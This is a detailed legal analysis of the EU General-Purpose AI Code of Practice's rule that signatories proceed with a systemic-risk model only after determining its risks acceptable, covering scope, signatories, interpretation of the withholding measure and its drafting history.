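# Obligations to withhold or restrict models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

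## The Code, the law behind it and who is bound

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers of the most capable AI models commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its large-scale risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they commit to withhold, withdraw or recall the model, or restrict access to it, as necessary.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and binds every company within its scope. Independent experts wrote the Code to help companies comply with the Act, and companies may choose whether to sign it. Most of the detail about stopping a release is in the Code, but the Commission's enforcement powers come from the Act.

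### Which models count

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built on it, such as a chatbot. The definition of a general-purpose model that accompanies Article 51 covers any model that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the working threshold at 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) during training.

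The commitment to withhold applies to a much smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51(1) of the EU's AI Act, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

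In practice, training compute mostly determines which models are classified as posing systemic risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the notice can fall due during training. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider may challenge the presumption by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its training compute.

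In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to update this threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption and explore thresholds based on capability. They said they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. If the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, more and more companies below the frontier will have to make a formal determination under the withholding commitment about models that add little to the risk already on the market.

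### What the Act requires of their providers

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider's location is irrelevant, so an American company that supplies a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

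Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties, which CSET summarises as follows:

- run evaluations of the model that help to find systemic risks and reduce them;
- judge how serious any such risks are and bring them down;
- keep a record of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model against both cyberattack and physical intrusion.

None of the four duties in Article 55 of the Act is a rule about release. The article does not specify what level of risk is too high or what a provider must do with a model that exceeds it. The Code fills that gap by making the decision whether to proceed part of assessing and mitigating risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks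 to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Placing on the market, making available and use

When these duties apply depends partly on two terms. *Making available* means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. *Placing on the market* means doing so for the first time. A company can therefore place a model on the market by letting anyone download its weights for free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists access through a programming interface, cloud services and integration into an application as ways to place a model on the market.

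According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds a model into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service has placed the model on the market, even if it never offers the model separately. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

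The Act does not define *use* for a model. The Code treats use as a separate activity from development and making available, so the term covers at least a signatory running its own model. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Signatories of the Code nevertheless undertake to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's life, including development before release.

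### The legal status of the Code

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. The Commission appointed that chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, who had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking, and they worked on it for nine months. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that the Code as a whole involved 13 independent experts and input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers.

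Signing is voluntary. By signing, a provider signals its intent to adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways.

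Some early commentary overstated how much certainty the Code offers. In July 2025 CSET wrote that it offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume that a company following the Code complied with the Act. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, has since stated that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant such a presumption. Only harmonised standards do. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

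Adherence to the Code is therefore evidence of compliance, but not conclusive proof. A signatory that has followed every measure is in a strong position, but the AI Office can still find that it has breached Article 55.

The 2026 regulation also changed the procedure for recognising a code. It removed the Commission's power to approve one by an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts to apply a statute. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Providers can still rely on a code that passes this assessment.

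A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but must show by other adequate means that it meets them. It may design its own process for judging risk, and it has not committed to Measure 4.2 of the Code, which makes proceeding with a model depend on the risk determination. The chapter is still likely to affect the provider, since CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the authorities will look for in any alternative. Whether a process with no stopping rule would satisfy Article 55 is an open legal question.

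The chapter's recitals discourage signatories from reading it narrowly. Signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. They recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. They also acknowledge the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. A principle of proportionality somewhat limits these demands by tying the degree of scrutiny and the detail of the paperwork to the size of the risk, and smaller companies may use simplified procedures.

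### Who has signed

The European Commission keeps a public list of signatories. The latest version has 21 companies that signed the whole Code and one that signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code, including Safety and Security | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI; also IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Pleias, LINAGORA and Open Hippo |
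| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
| Announced that it would not sign | Meta |

xAI took on the chapter that contains the withholding commitment and left the other two, so it has to show by alternative means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta is in the opposite position from the rest. It announced its refusal before the first signatures came in, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported, and it is still absent from the list. For any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, Meta has the duties of Article 55 without the Code's method of meeting them. The large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek among them, are missing from the list as well.

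The number of signatories is a poor measure of the chapter's reach. It rose from 26 on 1 August 2025 to 28 full signatories in an earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and has since fallen to 21. Eight names have dropped off the list since that version, none of them a leading model developer, and AI Studio Delta has joined. Many of the remaining signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the withholding commitment does not affect them now, though it would apply if they trained a large enough model. Coverage is good among the few companies at or near the frontier, whose signatures matter most. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all signed the chapter, as have Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

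### The ten commitments

The withholding measure is part of the fourth of the chapter's ten commitments and depends on most of the others. Signatories first adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk (Commitment 1). They identify the risks of each model (2), analyse them (3) and determine whether they are acceptable (4). They put in place safety mitigations, such as filters and staged access (5), and security mitigations against theft or unauthorised access (6). They send the AI Office a Model Report with their reasons for proceeding (7), allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company (8), report serious incidents (9), and keep records and publish summaries where necessary (10). If a signatory does not find the risks acceptable, it adds mitigations and starts again from identifying the risks. It must complete the full process at least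 once before placing the model on the market.

### When the duties apply

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The year between the second and third dates was a grace period for enforcement only. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company releasing a new model in January 2026 already had to comply, but the Commission could not yet demand information, require access to the model or order a recall. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

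The 2027 date applies to a shrinking set of models. It covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. It does not cover their successors.

The 2026 amendments changed none of these dates. Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain safety components of products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also rewrote parts of Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's calendar, but did not change Article 113(b), which started the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, or Article 111(3), which sets the 2027 deadline for older models. Nor did it amend Articles 51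 to 55, so the classification rules and the four duties are unchanged.

Only the Commission supervises these models and enforces the rules on them; national regulators do not. It has begun to use its powers. By November 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

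## What the withholding measure requires, clause by clause

Under Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories commit to setting and applying acceptance criteria, the tests by which they judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They also commit to "deciding whether or not to proceed" based on the result. Measure 4.1 details the criteria, and Measure 4.2, the withholding measure, details the decision.

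The withholding measure is short and has two parts. Its opening sentence allows a signatory to go ahead only with a favourable acceptance determination. The rest is a follow-up duty, which sets out what the signatory must do if it lacks that determination or can expect to lose it. Most of the difficulty is in working out how the two parts fit together.

### "Only proceed"

The words "only proceed" make a favourable determination necessary for going ahead with a model, but they do not create a right to release it, since Article 55 and other EU law still apply.

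The condition applies to a model's development, making available on the market and use. The Code takes this list almost unchanged from Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which, in the copy the Future of Life Institute publishes online, requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. The Code replaces "placing on the market" with "making available", which extends the condition from the first supply to every later one. The signatory therefore needs a determination that holds for as long as it supplies the model, not just on launch day.

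Two glossary entries widen the rule further. "Use" means use by the signatory "or other actors", so it includes the company's own use as well as its customers'. "Model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. If a signatory's staff work with a more dangerous version than the one it sells, it must assess that version too.

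The words "and/or" connect the three activities, which suggests that a signatory may decide on them together or separately. Separate decisions make sense because the risks differ. The Code lists release and distribution strategies among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a signatory could reasonably find it acceptable to keep testing a model internally but not to sell it.

### "Determined to be acceptable"

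The test is whether the signatory itself has determined that the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it writes the criteria, justifies them, and applies them, with a safety margin, to each risk and to the overall risk. It does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

The follow-up duty applies if the risks are "not determined to be acceptable". This covers a model that the signatory has judged too dangerous, and also one that it has not finished judging, perhaps because the test results were inconclusive. In either case, the signatory must not proceed. Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, refers more narrowly to whether a risk "could be determined to not be acceptable", which requires an adverse finding.

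The Code does not fix a level of risk that makes a model unacceptable, so it is inaccurate to say that it bans unacceptable models. A signatory with lenient criteria might release a model that many outside experts consider too dangerous, although it would have to justify those criteria and the Commission could challenge them. That summary also understates the rule, because even a harmless model has to wait until the signatory has determined that its risks are acceptable.

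CSET writes that providers should release a model only when all its systemic risks are at acceptable levels, but notes that providers choose those levels themselves. It still considers the rule meaningful because providers must choose the levels in advance, so they cannot easily relax their standards just before a launch.

How much this constrains a signatory depends on the quality of the procedure used to make the determination. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little operational guidance on turning its risk tier and threshold requirements into effective risk management. If that is right, two signatories could follow the chapter in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about very similar models.

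### Risks that will soon cease to be acceptable

The follow-up duty also applies to risks that are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". A signatory must therefore act while the risks are still determined to be acceptable. The Code does not define "soon". "Reasonably foreseeable" is normally an objective standard in law, so it would cover risks that a careful company would have foreseen, even if the signatory did not.

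Much of the evidence on whether a problem was foreseeable will come from the signatory's own documents. In its Framework, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. In its Model Report, it must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If a signatory reports that it will give a model new software tools in the spring, and that these tools could push the model into a higher tier, it would struggle to argue later that the problem was unforeseeable.

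The signatory must then take "appropriate measures" to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable prior to proceeding". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted 107 uses of the word in the safety and security part of an earlier draft and asked who would decide what it meant. The definition only partly answers that question. It sets the purpose for which the signatory chooses measures and against which the AI Office reviews them, but it does not specify the measures.

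### Restrict, mitigate, reassess

The measure then lists three steps. The signatory will:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
2. add safety mitigations, security mitigations or both;
3. identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance determination.

The word "and" joins the steps, so a signatory that wants to proceed must complete all of them. If it adds a filter, it must reassess the model before resuming the launch. Waiting and repeating the same tests is not enough either, because it must also add mitigations.

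The new assessment starts from the identification of risks, which matters because a mitigation can create problems of its own. According to the Code, for instance, training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make such behaviour harder to detect later. The new assessment may still be much shorter than the first, since Measure 1.2 allows signatories to keep any parts of the earlier assessment that remain appropriate.

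Suppose a signatory tests a model a month before launch and finds that it has reached a tier for offensive cyber capability that the planned safeguards do not adequately address. The signatory postpones the launch, adds filters to the model's outputs and assesses it again. If testers can still get around the filters, the signatory still has no favourable determination and must add further mitigations and reassess the model.

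The measure does not limit the number of rounds or set a date on which the halt expires. CSET reads the chapter as requiring signatories to repeat the process until every identified risk is at an acceptable level. A competitor's release does not end the halt, although the signatory may consider the capabilities of other models on the market when it reassesses its own model.

A signatory that cannot reach a favourable determination has three other options. It can abandon the model, in which case Commitment 6 still requires it to protect the model's parameters until it securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is already available for public download. It can also revise its acceptance criteria, since Measure 1.3 allows signatories to update their Frameworks. This option is the most obvious weakness in the loop. The signatory would have to justify the new criteria, record how and why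 it had changed them, and give the AI Office the revised Framework within five business days of confirming it. Those requirements make it difficult to relax the criteria unnoticed, but do not prevent it. Finally, it can withdraw from the Code, which the European Commission allows at any time, and prove compliance with Article 55 in another way.

### "As necessary"

The words "as necessary" leave the choice of restriction to the signatory. Given the same test results, one company might cancel a launch while another might limit the model to certain customers. The Code gives changes to licences and usage restrictions as examples of how to restrict supply, so the response can be fairly mild.

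The choice is still limited by the word "necessary". A restriction is presumably necessary if the signatory needs it to ensure that the risks are and remain acceptable, which is the aim of the follow-up duty. If a signatory responded to a serious biological risk with a new clause in its terms of service, the AI Office could reasonably ask how that clause would prevent misuse. In some cases no restriction may be necessary, for example where a risk is only foreseeable and the signatory will have better safeguards ready in time.

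Restricted supply also creates a tension within the measure. The opening sentence forbids making a model available without a favourable determination, and supplying it to a few customers still makes it available. Yet the follow-up duty lists restricted supply among the responses when a provider lacks that determination.

The two fit together most naturally if the restriction is part of what the signatory assesses. A model available only to vetted users poses a different risk from the same model made generally available, and the signatory may supply it to those users once it has determined that the remaining risk is acceptable. Measure 5.1 supports this reading, since its examples of safety mitigations include limiting access to vetted users and expanding access gradually.

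A looser approach would let the signatory restrict supply first and reassess later. That may be unavoidable for a model already on the market, because a new assessment takes time and the alternative is to cut off every customer at once. For an unreleased model, this approach would leave the measure's opening sentence with very little effect.

### Development is in the rule but not in the restrictions

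The opening sentence covers all three activities, but the restrictions that follow concern only the market.

| Activity | Does the "only proceed" rule apply? | Restrictions expressly listed |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Yes | None |
| Making available on the market | Yes | Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Use | Yes | Customers' use only, through licences, usage restrictions, withdrawal or recall |

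No step expressly requires a signatory to stop training a model or using it internally. A signatory could therefore argue that it complies if it keeps the model off the market and adds mitigations while it continues training.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A company that keeps training a model after an adverse determination is proceeding with its development in the ordinary sense of the words. The words "in particular" introduce the three steps, which suggests that a signatory may have to take other "appropriate measures" as well, and these could include a pause in training. Some of the risks that signatories must always consider, such as loss of control, can also arise before a model reaches any customer.

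However, the rule cannot forbid all training. The Code's safety mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests and removing harmful material from its training data. Both are forms of development, and the follow-up duty may require them while the opening sentence forbids the signatory to proceed.

The opening sentence also creates a timing problem. The full assessment may come as late as just before release, so a signatory may have no determination for much of the training period. Read literally, the sentence would then prevent any signatory from starting to train a model. The drafters can hardly have intended this, because Measure 1.2 provides for simpler evaluations during development, at trigger points such as a given amount of training compute. Depending on the results, the signatory may have to deepen its assessment or carry out a full one.

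A workable interpretation is that the rule on development takes effect once a full assessment is due during training and the signatory does not reach a favourable determination. The signatory would then have to stop work that increases the risk, but could continue work that reduces it. This is an inference from the chapter's structure, and a signatory could defend a narrower reading. The distinction between the two kinds of work would also be hard to apply, since a single training run can make a model both more capable and better behaved.

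Published summaries differ on whether the measure covers development. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* advises that signatories must correct an unacceptable risk before proceeding with development or deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes "go/no-go decisions" on development, release and use. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the same three activities in its template framework's decision process. CSET and the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, however, present the acceptance test as a condition for release. The broader summaries are closer to the Code's wording, which mentions development in Commitment 4, in the withholding measure, and in the requirement that the Model Report explain how the signatory decided to proceed.

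### A prohibition or a procedure?

On a strict reading, the measure prohibits a signatory from proceeding unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. On a looser reading, a signatory promises only to follow its own procedure of setting criteria, applying them, deciding whether to proceed and responding to any problems. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, is close to the looser reading. It describes a commitment to decide whether to continue, and presents mitigation as the response to unacceptable risks.

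Commitment 4 gives this reading some support. A company that considered an adverse determination, weighed it against commercial pressure and released the model anyway could claim its decision was "based on" the determination. But Commitment 4 refers to Measure 4.2 for its content, and the words "only proceed" in that measure are hard to reconcile with such a release. The follow-up duty also requires signatories to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". That phrase omits the word "determined", so the aim is for the risks to actually be acceptable.

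The recitals mostly support the strict reading, though not all equally:

- **Purpose.** A procedure that allowed release after an adverse finding would assess the risk without mitigating it, and the chapter's aim is to do both. This is the strongest of the arguments from the recitals.
- **Precaution.** The precautionary principle fits a rule that stops a model when the signatory has made no determination. But the only specific conclusion in the recital concerns the identification of risks, where signatories should extrapolate from trends in adoption and research. It offers limited support for a halt.
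- **Proportionality.** A signatory might argue that a minor doubt does not justify stopping a major product. But the recital is mainly about scrutiny and paperwork. It allows a shorter assessment of a less risky model and may support a milder restriction where that is sufficient. It does not allow a signatory to disregard the outcome of its assessment.

The measure is best understood as a conditional prohibition, and the signatory largely controls whether the condition is met. The strict reading better describes what follows an adverse or missing determination, because the signatory may not proceed. The looser reading has a point about how the signatory makes that determination, because the signatory applies its own criteria.

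The withholding measure has more than one reasonable interpretation, particularly on development. Christoph Winter said the same of many of the most consequential provisions in the Act's rules for general-purpose models. He is the general editor of a scholarly commentary on those rules, which the Institute for Law & AI introduced in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

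The AI Office is best placed to reduce this uncertainty. The European Commission says the office may issue guidance on concepts relevant to the Code, as well as on the Act. The office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission says signatories set up to help them apply the Code coherently. It could use guidance or the taskforce to specify which kinds of training a signatory must stop after an adverse determination and which it may continue.

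## How the provision changed from the first draft to the final text

The withholding measure took eight months to reach its final wording. The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, the third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025.

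Under the first two drafts, a signatory had to write down the conditions under which it would stop. Under the final text, it may not proceed unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The drafters strengthened that rule but removed much of what a signatory had to set out in advance, including the level of risk it would refuse to accept.

The table compares the operative words of the four texts. The three texts after the first draft are Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the same chairs' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

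| Text | Provision | Operative words | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Measure 14 | Signatories establish a process "to decide whether to proceed or not" | The signatory applies its own conditions for stopping |
| Second draft | Commitment 13 | Signatories establish a process "to decide whether and how to proceed" | The signatory applies its own conditions, which must cover unacceptable risk |
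| Third draft | Commitment II.5 | Signatories compare risks with their criteria "to inform the decision" whether to proceed | The signatory takes steps to make the risk acceptable and reassesses it before proceeding |
| Final text | Measure 4.2 | Signatories "only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable | The signatory does not proceed; it restricts the model as necessary, adds mitigations and reassesses |

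### The first two drafts: a process for deciding

Measure 14 of the first draft covered the possibility that a signatory's safety and security mitigations would not be enough. It required the signatory to describe its decision process in its Framework and to base each decision on a report about the model, the forerunner of today's Model Report. Three sub-measures set out what the process had to cover.

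Sub-Measure 14.1 required signatories to specify when they would not continue developing or deploying a model, and when they would remove an existing model from deployment or delete it. Sub-Measure 14.2 allowed them to resume development or deployment after improving their mitigations or by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. Sub-Measure 14.3 required them to disclose when outside bodies, such as the AI Office, would contribute to the decision or have to authorise it.

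The measure did not specify what the conditions for stopping had to be. Other parts of the draft set a partial minimum by requiring signatories to define a level of risk that would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards and to plan mitigations to keep each model below it. Even so, a company that met its own conditions for stopping could use the cost-benefit route to argue for continuing.

The second draft removed that option. Under Measure 13.2, a signatory that had decided not to proceed could resume only after adding appropriate mitigations and carrying out any assessments needed to show that the risk was below an unacceptable level. Measure 13.1 also required the conditions for stopping to cover mitigations too weak to keep a risk below the unacceptable level, and mitigations that left a lower risk inadequately controlled. Unless it had released the model openly, the signatory had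 to describe how it would take a released model out of service and fall back on another one. It also had to explain how decisions would reach its management body.

The new Measure 13.3 required signatories to say whether and how they would release models in stages, for instance by starting with vetted users or with a closed release before an open one. Measure 13.4 kept the disclosure of outside input but stated that signatories did not need anyone's authorisation. It cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

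In their explanatory note to Commitment 13, the drafters say that feedback on the first draft led to the fuller description of the decision process, including staged release, and to the clarification about outside authorisation. The note gives no reason for removing the cost-benefit route. Measure 5.3 of the same draft still encouraged signatories to consider benefits when justifying a deployment. The drafters probably wanted benefits to inform decisions about models with tolerable risks, but not to justify deploying a model whose risks were intolerable, though this is an inference.

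The drafters did explain another deletion. The first draft required signatories to send the AI Office the same report they used internally to make the decision. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that it would distort internal decisions. The drafters added, as an example, that legal departments might start requiring strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. They replaced the rule with a requirement that the Model Report include the reasoning behind the decision.

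### From "inform" to "only proceed"

The third draft merged Commitment 13 with the separate commitment on comparing a model's risks with the signatory's risk tiers. It moved the combined Commitment II.5 from the part on technical mitigation to the part on risk assessment. It also replaced "deployment" with "making available on the market" and "use". The second draft had treated deployment as both internal and external, and the new wording, which was closer to Article 55, still covered internal use.

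The new commitment looks weak on its own, because other considerations, such as a competitor's launch, can outweigh a comparison that merely "informs" a decision. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out much stricter, detailed measures in its separate Safety and Security section. These required a signatory that judged a risk unacceptable to take appropriate steps to bring it to an acceptable level. For an unreleased model, the signatory could add mitigations until the risk was acceptable or keep the model off the market. For a released model, it had to restrict supply, withdraw the model, recall it or "otherwise address" the risk. Before proceeding, it had to analyse the risks again and determine whether they were now acceptable.

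Some readers already took this to be a condition on release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which drew mainly on the third draft, specified that development or deployment would go ahead "only when risk is deemed acceptable". The drafters' note also supported this reading. It described development and deployment decisions as "taken based on that comparison", a closer link than "inform" suggests.

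The final text adopted the stronger language at both levels. In the version of Commitment 4 that the Future of Life Institute publishes, signatories decide whether to proceed "based on" the acceptance determination, and Measure 4.2 adds the "only proceed" rule. This changed more than the tone:

- **A missing determination now stops the model.** The third draft's duty to act began when the signatory deemed a risk unacceptable. The final rule also covers a signatory that has not reached a conclusion.
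- **The open-ended alternative is gone.** A signatory can no longer choose to "otherwise address" the risk of a released model.
- **The duty to look ahead is broader.** Under the third draft, signatories had to check at each training milestone whether the model might reach a tier without adequate mitigations before the next one. The final follow-up duty covers any risk that they can foresee will soon cease to be acceptable, including after release.

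The final chapter does not include notes explaining the changes from the third draft, so any account of why "inform" became "only proceed" is inference. The drafters had already written a near-prohibition into Measure II.5.2 and described it as such in their note, so they most likely changed the commitment because it understated the measure. They may also have wanted a clear rule to make up for the requirements they were removing elsewhere, but there is less evidence for that.

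### The unacceptable tier and the common scale

The largest loss was the duty to name an unacceptable level of risk. The second draft required signatories to define and justify at least one unacceptable tier for every systemic risk they identified. The third draft limited this duty to a list of selected risks. According to the drafters' note, stakeholders had said that tiers might not be appropriate for other risks. The final text still uses tiers but does not require signatories to label any unacceptable. Measure 1.1 of the final chapter requires the Framework to describe the acceptance criteria and the mitigations the signatory would need at each tier.

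An example in the third draft shows what the label could have achieved. It described a cyber tier at which a model could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. Before reaching that tier, the signatory would have needed security at level 4 on a scale developed by the research institute RAND, which, according to the draft, did not yet exist. A company that adopted the example would therefore have told the AI Office in advance that it could not yet develop such a model under its own rules. The drafters stressed that they did not endorse the example's content. The final text leaves each signatory to decide whether to write its criteria this way.

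The same draft required signatories to state, where appropriate, that no adequate mitigation existed for a given tier, and to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed. Neither is among the items that Measure 1.1 of the final chapter lists for a Framework, so the AI Office has less to hold a signatory to in a dispute.

The drafters also hoped to make signatories' limits comparable. In the first draft, they asked whether a standard or consensus on tiers of severity was emerging. In the second, they wanted tiers defined "where possible" on a fixed and comparable scale across signatories. They dropped this in the third draft because it contradicted the flexibility to define tiers in different ways. This reason is sound, since no single scale fits both a company that measures what a model can do and one that estimates expected harm. But the drafters could also have resolved the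 contradiction by narrowing the choice of measures, and they did not explain why they preferred flexibility.

### Performance indicators

The second draft introduced numerical key performance indicators (KPIs). The first draft had none, but its feedback form, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), invited respondents to propose one for each measure. The drafters' suggested KPIs included the share of identified risks with a defined unacceptable tier and the share of tiers with described mitigations or a statement that none existed. The target for both was 100%.

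The drafters removed all the indicators from the third draft and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final Code. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. In notes on individual evaluation measures, they explained that the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. They gave no separate reason for removing the indicator on unacceptable tiers, but it had the same weakness, because a company could have scored 100% by setting every unacceptable tier so high that no model would ever reach it.

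This loss mattered less for the withholding measure than for other parts of the Code because Commitment 13 never had its own indicator. A useful one is hard to imagine, since a high number of cancelled releases might reflect caution or poor planning, and a low number might reflect safe models or lenient criteria.

### Withdrawal plans, pauses and lesser risks

The first three drafts included a plan for taking a released model out of service. The second draft dropped the first draft's mention of deletion. The third required each Framework to detail the steps for ceasing to develop, supply or use a model and for falling back on another. The final text made withdrawal and recall possible duties under Measure 4.2, but Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description of the signatory's processes for assessing and mitigating risk, not a plan for carrying out those duties.

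The change has a practical drawback. Businesses that build products on a model need a replacement if its provider withdraws it, so a provider with no replacement to offer has a strong incentive to conclude that the risks are still acceptable. A careful signatory will prepare a replacement anyway, but the AI Office cannot cite a specific requirement to do so.

The drafters also removed an explicit reference to pausing development. Measure II.2.2 of the third draft required signatories to have procedures to detect changes in risk during training that would "warrant pausing development" for further assessment. Measure 1.2 of the final chapter, which governs evaluations over the same period, does not mention a pause. The final rule on proceeding with development may still require a pause, but signatories now have to infer that requirement.

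The requirements for risks below the unacceptable level also weakened. Under the second draft, poor control of such a risk was a ground for stopping. Measure II.5.1 of the third draft required a signatory that found the risks acceptable to consider whether they warranted more mitigation before it proceeded. The final Measure 4.2 omits this step, and Commitment 5 now sets acceptability as the aim of safety mitigations. A signatory may therefore proceed with a model that barely meets the criteria on the same terms as with one that meets them easily, subject to the safety margin.

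Two other parts of Commitment 13 moved elsewhere. The second draft treated staged release as a matter for the Framework, the third made it a "best efforts" duty, and the final text lists it among the examples of safety mitigations. The disclosure of outside input is now in Measure 1.1, which requires a signatory to describe whether and how governments or other outside actors influence its decision to proceed. This does not include independent evaluations, because the Code deals with them separately.

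### Who asked for the changes

The third draft records 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 responses to the survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. The explanatory notes usually attribute a change to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone, so readers can rarely trace a particular edit to a company or campaign group.

Respondents had little space to argue about the safety provisions. The AI Office gave them two weeks to comment on the first draft and asked them to rate each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly unchanged. Each written answer on the risk-assessment measures was limited to 500 characters, compared with 2,000 for the transparency and copyright measures.

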